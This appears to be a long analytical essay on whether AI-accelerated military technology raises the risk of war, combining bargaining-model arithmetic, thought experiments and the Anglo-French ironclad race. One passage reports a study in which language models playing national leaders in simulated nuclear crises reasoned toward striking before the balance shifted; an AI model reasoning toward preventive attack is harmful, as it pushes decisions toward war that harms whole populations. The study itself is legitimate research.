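# Rapid Change in Military Technology and the Risk of War During the Transition

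## The claim that faster military change is more dangerous

New weapons change what states can expect to win or lose by fighting, and scholars of international relations have long counted such changes among the causes of war. In recent years, several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have argued that faster change is more dangerous. They expect AI to take over much of the world's scientific research, including weapons research, and so to compress roughly a century of military progress into a decade. The transition period is the time when new weapons are changing the military balance and states have not yet adapted to them. On this view, it would be unusually dangerous, whatever balance followed.

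The claim has two parts. The first is a forecast that AI will speed up changes in military technology this much. The second is that if military technology changed this fast, for whatever reason, war would become more likely during the change. One can doubt the forecast and still accept the second part, and most of the evidence from before AI is relevant only to the second part.

### Two thought experiments

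In the essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work) would do the next century's research in a matter of years. To illustrate the military effect, Aschenbrenner asks readers to imagine that the military developments of the twentieth century had taken less than ten years. Horses, rifles and trenches would have given way to modern tank armies within a couple of years. Supersonic fighters, nuclear weapons and intercontinental missiles would have followed a couple of years later. A couple of years after that, armies would have had stealth aircraft and precision weapons that could destroy an enemy before it detected them.

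Aschenbrenner means this as a forecast as well as an illustration. He expects new weapons of mass destruction, and new defences against them, to repeatedly overturn the arrangements that keep nuclear states from attacking each other. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024), he said that if two rivals were neck and neck, mutual deterrence would be something that "keeps changing every few weeks".

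In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025) imagine the discoveries, inventions and upheavals of 1925 to 2025 happening in the ten years after 1925. The Second World War lasts about seven months and ends with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb, starts in October 1926, and the attack on Hiroshima follows three months later. The Cuban missile crisis, the thirteen-day confrontation of 1962 over Soviet missiles in Cuba, lasts 31 hours. President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum, and the Soviet officer Vasily Arkhipov has less than an hour to talk his submarine's captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo. MacAskill and Moorhouse also cite the recollection of Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations and believed that if the Americans had had to decide within 24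 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

A shorter period of real history gives a baseline for both stories. In August 1914, armies still had lancers and trained for the bayonet charge. Forty-three years later, in August 1957, the Soviet Union launched the first successful flight of an intercontinental ballistic missile. At ten times the pace, the same change would take just over four years.

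| Event | Date | Time since August 1914 | At ten times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tanks in battle | September 1916 | 2 years 1 month | 2½ months |
| Atomic bomb on Hiroshima | August 1945 | 31 years | 3 years 1 month |
| First test of a full hydrogen bomb | November 1952 | 38 years 3 months | 3 years 10 months |
| First intercontinental missile flight | August 1957 | 43 years | 4 years 4 months |

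A young officer in 1914 could have seen all the changes in that table during his career. At ten times the speed, they would fit into little more than one American presidential term, and the twelve years between Hiroshima and the missile would become about fourteen months. This baseline measures only the speed of change, and it is poor evidence that fast change causes war. The period includes both world wars, but those wars did much to produce the weapons.

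### Why the acceleration has to be uneven

MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if every process in history sped up tenfold, including thought, negotiation and the building of institutions, the same events would follow in the same order and only the dates would change. In their fast-forward decade, the United Nations and NATO also appear quickly, within eight months. The danger comes from processes that do not speed up as much as the rest.

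MacAskill and Moorhouse offer another version of the thought experiment, in which the technology of 1925 to 2025 arrives at its historical pace but people are awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day, about a tenth of normal waking time. On this account, speeding up technology amounts to slowing down everything that cannot speed up with it. The main things they think would lag are human thought, dealings between people, learning by trial and error, and institutions that run on fixed schedules. As an example of the last, they cite the US drug regulator during the COVID pandemic. Although people were trying to hurry, it held a key meeting on emergency authorisation of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the trial results were announced, possibly because it must give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings.

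Some technologies would also advance faster than others. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the fastest gains where researchers can work by reasoning or simulation, as in mathematics and computer science, and slower gains where experiments take time or money. If they are right, cyberattack and sensor-data analysis would presumably improve faster than ships and missile silos.

Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, give a military example of this mismatch. In their example, AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030, so by 2040 the field would stand where the old pace would have put it in 2130. The United States plans twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles, and a submarine of this kind serves for decades. Before the last of the twelve first deployed, the science of finding submarines would be fifty years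 beyond where the old pace would have taken it by the end of that boat's planned life. Missile submarines deter because an enemy cannot find them, so the fleet could lose its purpose while some of it was still new. Pruet and colleagues write that no existing structure or experience prepares governments for "a century of military science occurring every decade".

The factor of ten is a supposition, and Pruet and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a sound way to project AI's effect on science. The example also leaves out faster progress in hiding submarines. Some of that progress would help submarines already at sea, but no navy can rebuild its hulls as quickly as research advances.

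Whether faster military change is more dangerous therefore depends largely on whether adaptation could speed up as well. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, consider a race to build advanced AI profoundly dangerous, but list several ways such AI might help keep the peace. It could help states monitor arms control agreements, reduce misperception, and perhaps let governments make promises they could not later break. MacAskill and Moorhouse likewise accept that AI advisers might help significantly, but still expect human brains and institutional schedules to limit how fast adaptation can happen.

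"More dangerous" can also mean either a higher risk each year or a higher risk over the whole transition. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that an explosion of new technology would significantly raise the risk of global catastrophe per year, for many years, but they expressly do not argue that fast progress is worse than slow progress. These positions are compatible because a faster transition is also shorter. As an invented example, if a 43-year transition carries a 1 per cent chance of a great war each year, the chance of at least one such war during the transition is 1 − 0.99⁴³, or about 35 per cent. If the same transition took 4.3 years, the yearly risk would have to reach about 9.6 per cent to produce the same total. At 5 per cent a year, each year would be five times as dangerous as in the slower transition, but the total risk would be lower, at about 20 per cent.

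The weaker form of the claim is that faster change raises the danger per year, and the stronger form is that it raises the total danger over the whole transition. The stronger form holds only if yearly risk rises, roughly speaking, by a larger proportion than the pace of change does. Uneven acceleration might make this happen. If each new weapon brought a fixed amount of danger whenever it arrived, faster change would spread the same total danger over fewer years. The total rises if states have less chance to adapt to each weapon before the next one arrives.

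### Rate, lead and the speed of decisions

The claim that faster military change is more dangerous is about the rate of technological change. People discussing fast military change often confuse this rate with the size of one side's lead or the speed of decisions in battle.

Aschenbrenner's most vivid comparisons are about technological leads. He writes that existing forces would resemble "a 19th century brigade of horses and bayonets" next to the arsenals that superintelligence would produce. His main historical example is the Gulf War of 1991, in which he estimates that the American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. The coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000 in a ground war of 100 hours. The war is good evidence of what a large gap can do once fighting starts, but it provides very little evidence about the effects of rapid change, because a gap can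 open slowly and two states can advance quickly without a gap opening between them.

Faster change does turn the same lead in time into a larger lead in technology. At ten times the historical pace, a state two or three years behind on the calendar is twenty or thirty years behind in technology, which was the gap between Iraq and the coalition in the Gulf War. This is roughly why Aschenbrenner suggests that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence might be as decisive as the coalition's advantage. Delays that hardly mattered in the past, such as those caused by a late budget or a failed prototype, would matter a great deal.

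Decision speed is the time that leaders and commanders have to decide once a crisis or battle is under way. Rendall and colleagues treat it separately from worries about the balance of power. They say a race could hasten the automation of warfare and leave less time to deliberate. But time to deliberate can be short even without rapid technological change. Since the 1960s, leaders have had to plan for missile warnings of half an hour or less, including in years when weapons changed slowly. The 31-hour Cuban crisis is also a matter of decision speed. Faster invention would shorten the time between confrontations, and so the time to learn from the last one, but it would not by itself shorten a confrontation over missiles already on their way to an island.

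### How speed could lead to war

Deterrence means dissuading enemies from attacking by convincing them that an attack would fail or do them more harm than good. Between nuclear powers, it depends on a second-strike force, nuclear weapons that would survive an enemy's first strike and could be used to retaliate. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how nuclear policy came to rest on this ability to retaliate and then, from the early 1960s, on mutually assured destruction, the idea that neither side could win a nuclear war and so neither should start one. An arms race occurs when rival states expand or improve their forces in response to each other.

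A state starts a preventive war because it expects to be weaker later. It makes a pre-emptive attack because it believes the other side is about to strike. Writers on AI tend not to distinguish between the two. Pruet and colleagues, for instance, describe a lagging state that might "preemptively hobble" its rival's AI programme, but this attack would be preventive, because the state fears falling behind for good.

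Four routes could lead from rapid change to war:

- Power may shift so suddenly that a state which can defend itself today expects to be at a rival's mercy soon, and prefers to fight while it can.
- Governments may lose track of who is stronger, and two governments that both expect to win have less reason to settle.
- New weapons may give an advantage to whoever strikes first, so that both sides become quicker to attack in a crisis.
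- Safeguards such as treaties, hotlines and secure systems of command may arrive late, well after the weapons that they exist to control.

Pruet and colleagues emphasize time to respond in their discussion of sudden power shifts. A government that believes it has time to answer a disruption has less reason to attack, while fear that an opponent will soon gain an advantage makes preventive war attractive. If AI's benefits came gradually, the side that was behind would lose by attacking and could tolerate waiting, but if they came abruptly, it might see waiting as worse than war.

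Uncertainty about a rival's strength depends partly on what spies and sensors can detect. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* recounts that when the Soviet Union secretly tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, American and British weather aircraft collected the radioactive debris, yet some senior American officials still did not want to believe it. AI leaves no such debris, and Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count it like planes or missiles. Pruet and colleagues ask whether a state might make major discoveries inside a data centre with hardly any outward sign. Faster change would increase the uncertainty, because any estimate of a rival's strength would go out of date sooner.

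Speed is less directly connected to first strikes. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) links the incentive to strike first with a belief that AI favours the attacker, which makes each side fear that waiting will give the other the advantage. Whether AI does favour the attacker depends on what the new weapons do, and a rapid change that favours defenders should weaken the incentive. Speed therefore matters here mainly because an offensive weapon could enter service before anyone has a defence against it.

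The most direct sign of uneven acceleration is that safeguards arrive late. Rendall and colleagues observe that the superpowers took decades to develop imperfect strategies and procedures for managing the risk of nuclear war, and that nothing comparable exists for AI more advanced than humans.

### What kinds of evidence there are

No state has experienced a tenfold acceleration in the development of military technology, so all the evidence is indirect. Formal models can show when a shift in power gives rational states a reason to fight, but only under the models' own assumptions. The arms races before 1914 and after 1945 were fast for their time, though there are few of them and each had other sources of tension. Statistical studies cover far more disputes and wars, but they measure military spending and national resources much better than they measure the pace of technological change.

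Current data can show whether military change has begun to speed up. For example, *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* reports that the war in Ukraine has cut development cycles for AI-enabled weapons from years to months. The same may not be true of submarines. The remaining evidence has to come from expert analysis, much of which concerns weapons that nobody has built.

Researchers can deliberately vary the balance of power in experiments. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), language models played the leaders in simulated nuclear crises, and in every game built around a power transition, their reasoning included a motive to act before the balance shifted. The output of one model, Claude, cited a statement in the scenario that the opportunity might not come again, so the result partly reflects how the designers wrote the game.

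## What formal models say about sudden shifts in power

A power shift is a change in how well each of two states could expect to do in a war between them. Political scientists study the dangers of such shifts with bargaining models, which are games with a few exact rules. Two states want the same thing, either can propose a division or go to war, and each picks whatever gives it more. The modeller works out when some division would satisfy both states. These models leave out most of what real governments are like, but they are useful for checking whether a proposed reason for war is coherent, and for seeing how much of the danger comes from the speed of a shift and how much from its size.

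### Why war needs an explanation

A state that expects to grow weaker has a reason to fight while it still can, but *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) argues that this alone does not explain a war. Fighting destroys things that both sides value, so both would be better off if they could agree on roughly the outcome a war would produce and avoid fighting it. An explanation of a war therefore has to include why the two sides failed to reach such an agreement, not just why one of them found fighting attractive.

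Fearon gives the example of two states bargaining over $100. Either can go to war, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is therefore worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each, so both prefer any split that leaves each with more than $30. More generally, suppose the prize is worth 1, state A would win a war with probability p, and the war would cost the two states c_A and c_B. A will accept any share above p − c_A, and B will let A have any share below p + c_B. As long as war costs anything, there is a range of bargains between those two figures.

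That range exists for any value of p. A state that would almost certainly lose a war gets a small share and its rival a large one, but neither gains by fighting. In this simplest model, then, a big technological lead changes the terms of the peace but does not cause war by itself.

Fearon finds two main ways rational states could still fail to reach the bargain. One is that each side has private information about its own strength or resolve, and reasons to bluff. If both states in the $100 example were certain of victory, each would value war at $80, and no split could satisfy both. With these costs, bargaining fails whenever the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 140 per cent, for instance when each puts its chance of winning at 75 per cent. Talking may not correct these estimates. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–5, Japan had no way to convince Russia of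 its army's quality, and explaining how it planned to win could have spoiled the plan.

Fearon notes that analysts in different countries may draw different conclusions about how a technology will affect a battle. New weapons presumably make such disagreements more common. He does not count them as fully rational, because perfectly rational people with the same information should reach the same estimate. But he suspects that limits on rationality may matter more here than secrets do. If hidden strength were the main problem, governments would often take a rival's firmness in a crisis as a sign that the rival was militarily stronger than expected, and Fearon knew of no clear case in which one did.

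The other reason states fail to reach a bargain is a commitment problem, which means that a state cannot credibly promise not to use power it will gain later. Fearon also accepted, with reservations, that states might fight over something they cannot divide, such as a throne. Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), replied that two states could always draw lots for an indivisible prize, with the same odds a war would give them, and avoid the losses of fighting. The obstacle is that the loser of the draw might refuse to hand over the prize, which is also a commitment problem.

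### Promises that nobody can enforce

Suppose a rising state is still weaker than a declining one. The rising state does not want to be attacked now, so it has every reason to offer concessions, both immediately and in the future. But its promises of future concessions are not credible, because once it is stronger it can demand better terms, and no higher authority can hold it to its word. The declining state knows this, so it compares war now with the peace it would have to accept later.

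In Fearon's account, the declining state fears the terms of the later peace, even if it does not expect an attack. Each side knows the other's strength and motives, and both would rather avoid the losses of a war. If this is right, better intelligence and more honest diplomacy would do little to solve a pure commitment problem, though they might help with disagreements about who is stronger.

In *The Inefficient Use of Power*, Powell (2004) found the same structure in models of quite different conflicts. In one, a poor majority holds power during an economic slump, when the rich could stage a coup. The majority would promise low taxes to prevent it, but will have no reason to keep them low once the economy recovers and the danger passes, so the rich seize power while they can. In another, a government is temporarily too weak to defeat a rebel group. It cannot buy the rebels off with concessions,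 because everyone expects it to take them back when it recovers.

From these cases Powell derived a general condition for bargaining to fail:

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

Here B is the total value, present and future, of what the two sides have to divide. M₁(t) and M₂(t) are the amounts that each could secure by using force at time t, and δ is a discount factor, a number below 1 that measures how much the players value the next period compared with this one. The left side is the growth in one player's power over a single period. The right side is the bargaining surplus, which is what remains after each player receives what it could get by force. Powell proved that when one player's power grows by more than the surplus in one period, every equilibrium of the game involves a wasteful use of force. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only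 its own strategy. This result is the formal basis for the common claim that large, rapid shifts in power cause war.

### A worked example

In a simplified version of the model, two states divide a prize worth 1 in every period. A war settles who gets the prize in the current period and all remaining ones. The states value later periods as much as the current one, and for now war costs nothing.

Suppose two states are dividing a prize worth 1 in each of two remaining periods, and the declining state would win a war with probability p₁ today or p₂ next period. If it fights now, it has a p₁ chance of winning both prizes, which is worth 2 × p₁. If it waits, its rival can concede at most the whole of this period's prize, worth 1. Next period the rival will be stronger and will concede only what the declining state could then expect to get by fighting, which is p₂. Waiting is therefore worth at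 most 1 + p₂, and war follows when 2 × p₁ is greater than 1 + p₂.

Suppose the declining state has a 0.7 chance of winning a war today, so that fighting now is worth 1.4. If its chance will fall to 0.6, waiting is worth up to 1.6, so peace is possible. If its chance will fall to 0.3, waiting is worth at most 1.3, so it attacks.

Adding a small cost of war shows why this outcome is wasteful. Say that a war costs each side 0.04. In the second case, fighting now leaves the declining state with 1.36 and the rising state with 0.56. Both would do better under a deal that gave the declining state the whole prize this period and 0.38 of it next period, since they would then get 1.38 and 0.62. But next period the rising state could fight and expect 0.7 − 0.04 = 0.66, which is more than the 0.62 the deal would leave it. It would break the deal, and the declining state knows that today. (If the two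 sides' costs added up to more than 0.1, a tenth of one period's prize, the argument for war would disappear. The example is close to the line.)

The same reasoning works for any number of periods. With n periods left and a chance p of winning, fighting now is worth n × p. Waiting is worth at most 1 for this period, plus (n − 1) times the chance that the declining state will have next period. Rearranging the terms, war follows when

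(n − 1) × (the next fall in its chance of winning) > 1 − p

The left side is what the declining state loses by waiting, because its prospects worsen in each of the n − 1 later periods. The right side is the most the rival can offer in compensation. A state with a 0.7 chance of winning already expects 0.7 of this period's prize from a war, so receiving the entire prize adds only 0.3.

| Periods left | Chance of winning now | Chance next period | Value of fighting now | Most it can get by waiting | Result |
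|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | Peace |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 | War |
| 5 | 0.7 | 0.65 | 3.5 | 3.6 | Peace |
| 5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 3.5 | 3.4 | War |

With five periods left, the states stay at peace if the declining state loses 0.05 a period (4 × 0.05 = 0.2, less than 0.3) but go to war if it loses 0.1 a period (4 × 0.1 = 0.4, more than 0.3). Four falls of 0.05 and two falls of 0.1 both take the declining state from 0.7 to 0.5, but the states fight only when that loss is compressed into two periods.

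The risk of war also depends on how many periods remain. A fall from 0.7 to 0.6 is harmless with two periods left but leads to war with five, because there is more to lose. Speeding up military change is therefore dangerous in this model only if the things states fight over stay valuable for as long as before. Land, trade routes and political independence presumably do. If they also lost their value ten times sooner, that would roughly cancel the effect of faster military change.

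### How much depends on speed

The example leaves out most of the destruction war causes, which greatly affects the result. Powell analyses a version with no final period, in which war destroys a fraction d of everything at stake and the rising state's chance of winning increases once, by Δ, and then stays constant. If both states care about the distant future almost as much as the present, war is certain when Δ × (1 − d) > d.

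| Share of the prize that war destroys | Power shift needed for war |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | more than 0.11 |
| 20 per cent | more than 0.25 |
| 30 per cent | more than 0.43 |
| 50 per cent | more than 1, which is impossible |

Under these assumptions, if a war would destroy half of what the two states are fighting over, no shift in power is large enough to justify starting it. In this model, a preventive war between nuclear powers would make sense only if the attacker expected to escape most of the retaliation. Rapid technological change might create that expectation, but the new weapons would have to reduce the damage the attacker expected to suffer as well as change the odds of winning.

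Powell's formula also assumes that the shift happens in one step. Krainin (2015), in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, allowed it to take any number of periods and found that war follows under a wider set of conditions than earlier models had suggested. Relatively slow shifts can cause preventive war if they persist, and the war may come only after a delay. This complicates the concern about compression, because the risk of war may depend on the total size of the shift and hardly at all on its speed.

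One can see how far this goes by applying Powell's reasoning to several periods at once. Over k periods, the rising state can hand over at most the whole prize each time. After that, it will insist on at least what its new strength would win by force. Peace cannot last through the whole shift if

δᵏ × (the rising state's later chance of winning) − (its present chance) > d ÷ (1 − d)

If governments barely discount the future, δᵏ stays close to 1 and only the size of the shift matters, as Krainin's result suggests. If they discount it noticeably, the speed of the shift matters too.

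Suppose, as an invented example, that the rising state's chance of winning climbs steadily from 0.3 to 0.6 and that war destroys 10 per cent of the prize, which makes the right side 0.11. Suppose also that governments value each year 5 per cent less than the year before. If the shift takes four years, the left side is 0.19 and war follows. At seven years the left side is 0.12, still just high enough for war, but at eight years it is 0.10 and peace becomes possible. Over 43 years, the time from the lancers of 1914 to the first intercontinental missile, the left side is well below zero. Making that 43-year shift ten times as fast would therefore lead to war where peace had been possible.

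The answer is sensitive to the discount rate, which I have no good way to pin down from these models.

At 1 per cent a year, the same shift would rule out lasting peace even if it took 37 years. So patient governments have reason to fear slow decline as well as fast, and speed adds most to the danger when leaders look only a few years ahead.

Rapid technological change could also make war more likely without any shift in power. Powell points out that armed peace costs money, which most bargaining models ignore. If two states must spend heavily every year to deter each other, one of them may prefer to fight once and then stop paying. In a simple model with very patient states, at least one prefers war whenever war would destroy a smaller share of resources than the two together spend on defence. Powell cites a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the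 Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or dictatorship. If weapons went out of date ten times sooner, deterrence would probably cost more, unless weapons also became much cheaper to develop and build.

### Bargaining over the shift itself

The models so far treat shifts in power as outside the states' control. Thomas Chadefaux, in *Bargaining over Power* (2011), asked why the rising state would not agree to gain less power. In the two-period example, the declining state attacks because its chance of winning is about to drop from 0.7 to 0.3. If the rising state gave up a quarter of that gain, so that the declining state's chance fell only to 0.4, waiting would be worth as much as fighting, and any cost of war would make both sides prefer peace. Chadefaux showed that when states with complete information can negotiate over the sources of their power, power shifts never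 lead to war. Where war does occur, something must have made those negotiations impossible or too expensive.

Fearon had made a similar point more briefly, arguing that a rising state can have an incentive to give away some of its new strength. He sees an example in the old European practice of "compensation," in which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too.

The objection is a good one, but it leaves the problem of whether states can reach a bargain over the shift in power itself. Two governments can bargain over a fortress or a number of battleships because both can see whether the other has complied. Growth in an economy or in scientific knowledge is harder to cap, and even harder to hand over. Negotiations also take time. If power shifts within months, the states may not finish a bargain over the shift before it has happened. Speed can therefore cause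 war in a way that the models with fixed periods do not capture.

Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro observe in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that most large and rapid power shifts come from a decision to arm. A state that can see its rival arming can threaten to attack before the weapons are ready, and the threat deters the rival from arming. They found that peace prevails when such decisions are fully visible, however large the shift would have been.

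In the two-period example, a state will build a weapon only if it thinks it can hide the programme. A state with a 0.3 chance of winning can expect about 0.6 over two periods if it does nothing. If it secretly builds a weapon that will raise its chance to 0.7, it can expect 0.3 now and 0.7 later, or 1.0 in total. If its rival notices and attacks at once, it can expect only 0.6, minus its losses from the war.

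A state that sees its rival has reason to arm in secret may attack on suspicion alone. In Debs and Monteiro's model, the state attacked may not have been arming at all, as in their example of the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. This may be the most relevant formal model for weapons research that happens inside data centres. It also suggests that inspection could do more for peace than slowing research down, provided that inspectors can recognise weapons research when they see it.

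### First strikes and mutual fear

Powell argues that pre-emptive attack has the same structure as preventive war, although the attacker is worried about the next few hours rather than the next few years. Suppose a state is more likely to win if it strikes first than if it is struck first. Choosing to negotiate gives the other side the chance to strike first, so power shifts against the state as soon as it decides to talk. With patient states, the threshold is the same as for preventive war: no stable bargain exists when the gap between a state's two chances of winning, multiplied by (1 − d), is greater than d. If war would destroy 20 per cent of the prize (d = 0.2), the gap has to be larger than 0.25, which is the gap when a state has a 62.5 per cent chance of winning if it goes first and a 37.5 per cent chance if it goes second.

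Fearon compares the situation to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to. Repeated dealings do not solve this, because a gunslinger who has been killed cannot retaliate.

He doubts, however, that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves. Even in July 1914, when European leaders seem to have held extreme views about the value of striking first, they had lived at peace with the same weapons for some time. He thinks it more plausible that such advantages narrow the range of acceptable bargains and so make other problems harder to solve. Preventive motives seem more common to him, and he quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's judgement that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

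Fearon also separates three things people mean when they say a weapon favours the attacker. It may improve the attacker's odds of winning, and only this creates the gunslingers' problem. It may reduce the attacker's losses from fighting, which narrows the range of bargains without closing it. Or it may make total victory and total defeat both more likely, and stalemate less likely. States that care most about survival may then become more cautious, so such a weapon could make war less likely. An argument that a new technology is dangerous because it is "offensive" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which of these effects the technology has.

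In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling described how fear of a first strike might reinforce itself. In his example, a householder with a gun comes downstairs at night and meets a burglar who also has a gun. Each might be content to see the other leave. But the householder may shoot because he thinks the burglar is about to, and the burglar may be about to shoot only because he thinks the same of the householder. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

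According to Fearon, Powell later argued that no such spiral arises between rational adversaries. Fearon finds it far-fetched that two states that both prefer peace would fail to tell each other so. This objection seems right for a slow crisis between governments that talk, but it is weaker if the two sides have only minutes to decide or do not trust their own warning systems. New weapons with new sensors could well produce both conditions.

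Robert Jervis's *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978) deals with the longer period before any crisis. The security dilemma is that a state arming to protect itself often makes its neighbours less safe. Jervis argued that its severity depends on how easy attack is compared with defence (the offence-defence balance) and on whether states can tell each other's offensive weapons from defensive ones. If they can, a peaceful state can show its intentions by buying only defensive weapons; otherwise, every purchase looks like a possible threat. He considered the situation most dangerous when attack has the advantage and the weapons are indistinguishable.

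Rapid change could push states towards that combination for a while, because nobody has yet seen how the new weapons will be used. Software that finds flaws in computer networks, for example, can be used to repair those flaws or to break in, whereas a fort has an obvious purpose.

Fearon accepts that the security dilemma may foster arms races and competition for territory, but he does not think it explains war. If a state arms and its neighbour attacks in response, either the first state foresaw the attack and should have preferred a bargain, or it misjudged its neighbour, which leaves unexplained why the two did not clear up the misunderstanding. The security dilemma is therefore best understood as making the other problems worse, because it gives states more private information to misread and more power shifts to fear.

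### Gradual and abrupt gains from AI

Pruet and colleagues apply this kind of reasoning to AI in a simple scenario with two countries. One leads in AI and can either race ahead or accept an agreement that keeps the two roughly equal. The other is permanently behind and can either try to cripple the leader's programme or wait. It has more reason to attack if additional resources, such as computing power, produce abrupt gains in AI capability than if they produce gradual ones. Their intermediate case is "spiky" AI, which is extraordinarily capable in a few narrow areas, such as cyber operations.

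In the five-period example, gentle improvement corresponds to the fall of 0.05 and abrupt improvement to the fall of 0.1. However, the attacker in that example is still the stronger state, with a 0.7 chance of winning, while the attacker in Pruet and colleagues' scenario is already behind. If its chance were only 0.3, the same rule would require the next fall to be larger than 0.175, which would take it below 0.125. A lagging state therefore has a reason to attack only if it expects to lose most of its remaining chance of winning. That condition fits the fear of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one state to get its way against all others and keep that position, but not ordinary competition in which the leader pulls slowly ahead.

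"Abrupt" in their paper means a jump in capability for a small increase in resources, which is not quite the same as a rapid change over time. The distinction matters for arms control. Powell discusses a model, also by Fearon, in which two states bargain over territory that makes its owner stronger. The states never fight as long as each small concession shifts power only a little, even though the state giving up land might seem to have reason to fight early, before the concessions weaken it. They can fight if some small concession, such as a mountain pass, could shift power a lot, although in some versions of the model the jump must be large.

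Limits on computing power would be concessions of this type. If AI capability rises smoothly with computing power, a country that concedes slightly too much puts itself at only a slight disadvantage. But if capability jumps at certain thresholds, a small mistake in the terms could be decisive, and both sides would have reason to refuse. Pruet and colleagues suggest that such thresholds might appear in military planning. Some moves look good for several steps and turn out badly only later, so a country whose AI can plan a few steps further could set traps that its opponent cannot see.

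Their argument is still verbal. They say game theory could make it exact, but they do not build the model. Nobody yet knows which case describes AI.

Even an exact model would give a threshold, not a probability. It could show that a fall of 0.1 gives a state reason to fight and a fall of 0.05 does not, but not how many wars a decade of such falls would cause. It therefore cannot settle whether compressing a transition raises the total risk of war or only the risk per year. *War Is in the Error Term* goes further, arguing that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining a particular war is much like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

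The models of preventive war also assume that both sides agree on how power will change. This assumption is the least likely to hold during a fast technological transition. A government deciding whether to attack would have to rely on a forecast about weapons that might not exist yet. A poor forecast could lead it to panic over a shift that never comes or to wait while a real one happens. This reliance on forecasts also makes the theory hard to test, as *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* points out, because researchers have to measure what leaders expected to happen to the balance of power, and records of armies and budgets show only what did happen.

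## Naval and land arms races before 1914

The theory of preventive war depends on what leaders expected, and written records of some of their expectations survive from the decades before 1914. In 1900 German naval planners forecast how their fleet would compare with Britain's twenty years later. German generals named 1917 as the year after which they might no longer be able to defeat Russia and France. Historians still disagree about how much such forecasts guided policy.

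Britain and France raced to build steam and then ironclad warships from the 1840s to the 1860s, but never fought each other. Britain and Germany competed in battleships from about 1900, but Britain did not attack while it was ahead. Germany and Russia enlarged their armies in the last years before 1914, and that race ended in a world war.

### Britain and France, 1840s to 1860s

According to Breemer's *The Great Race* (2011), a gunner from the Anglo-Dutch wars of the seventeenth century could have adjusted to a warship of the 1830s without much trouble. Over the next thirty years, almost everything about warships changed. The French navy adopted guns that fired explosive shells across its fleet in 1837, and the British followed in 1839. The screw propeller, which the Royal Navy tested from 1843, let a battleship carry an engine without paddle wheels, which took up space needed for guns. In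 1850 France launched Napoléon, the first battleship designed to rely on steam. Russian shells destroyed a squadron of wooden Turkish ships at Sinope in 1853, and in 1855 French floating batteries with four inches of iron plate survived repeated hits from a Russian fort.

France then combined steam, shell guns and armour in one large seagoing ship, the *Gloire*. Sondhaus, in *Ironclad Revolution*, dates the ship's plans to November 1857 and the start of construction to March 1858, when Napoleon III ordered five more ironclads of the same type. The designer, Dupuy de Lôme, promised that one such ship among a wooden fleet would be like a lion among sheep. By then, the wooden steam battleship had been the main measure of naval power for less than ten years.

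Steam let an invader cross the Channel without waiting for the wind, which alarmed British leaders and caused public scares in 1844–45, 1852 and 1859–60. The navy also worried that a new type of ship would cancel its advantage in numbers. That had been the explicit aim of Henri-Joseph Paixhans, the French artillery officer who promoted the shell gun in the 1820s. In 1858 the Admiralty was still comparing stocks of ship timber, of which France had nearly twice as much, while a British colonel was reporting that an iron-plated frigate was under construction at Toulon. Sir Baldwin Walker, who was responsible for the design of British warships, at first played down the reports because he expected such ships to be unstable and better guns to defeat their armour.

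Britain's settled policy was to avoid introducing new types of warship, because they would devalue its own fleet, the largest in the world, but to copy a new type quickly once a rival had built it. Walker soon decided it was time to do so, and HMS Warrior entered service in 1861, about a year after the Gloire. Warrior was nearly twice the French ship's size and had a hull made entirely of iron. France approved ten more seagoing ironclads in 1860, enough to bring its total to sixteen, but Britain produced more than four times as much pig iron. By 1864, according to the military history site StrategyPage's *The Great Anglo-French Ironclad Race, 1858-1870*, Britain had twice as many ironclads in commission as France. The race faded, and after Prussia defeated France in 1870–71, French military spending went mainly to the army.

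There is some disagreement about how serious the danger was. According to StrategyPage, there was no real reason for the panic, which at its height included a proposal to spend £4.15 million on turning London into a fortified camp. That may be too dismissive, because France did have a technical lead. But the lead lasted only about a year, during which France had at most a handful of ironclads and no easy way to land and supply an army in England. Relations between the British and French governments were also much better than the scares suggest. They fought Russia as allies from 1854 to 1856, in the middle of their naval rivalry, and signed a trade treaty in 1860.

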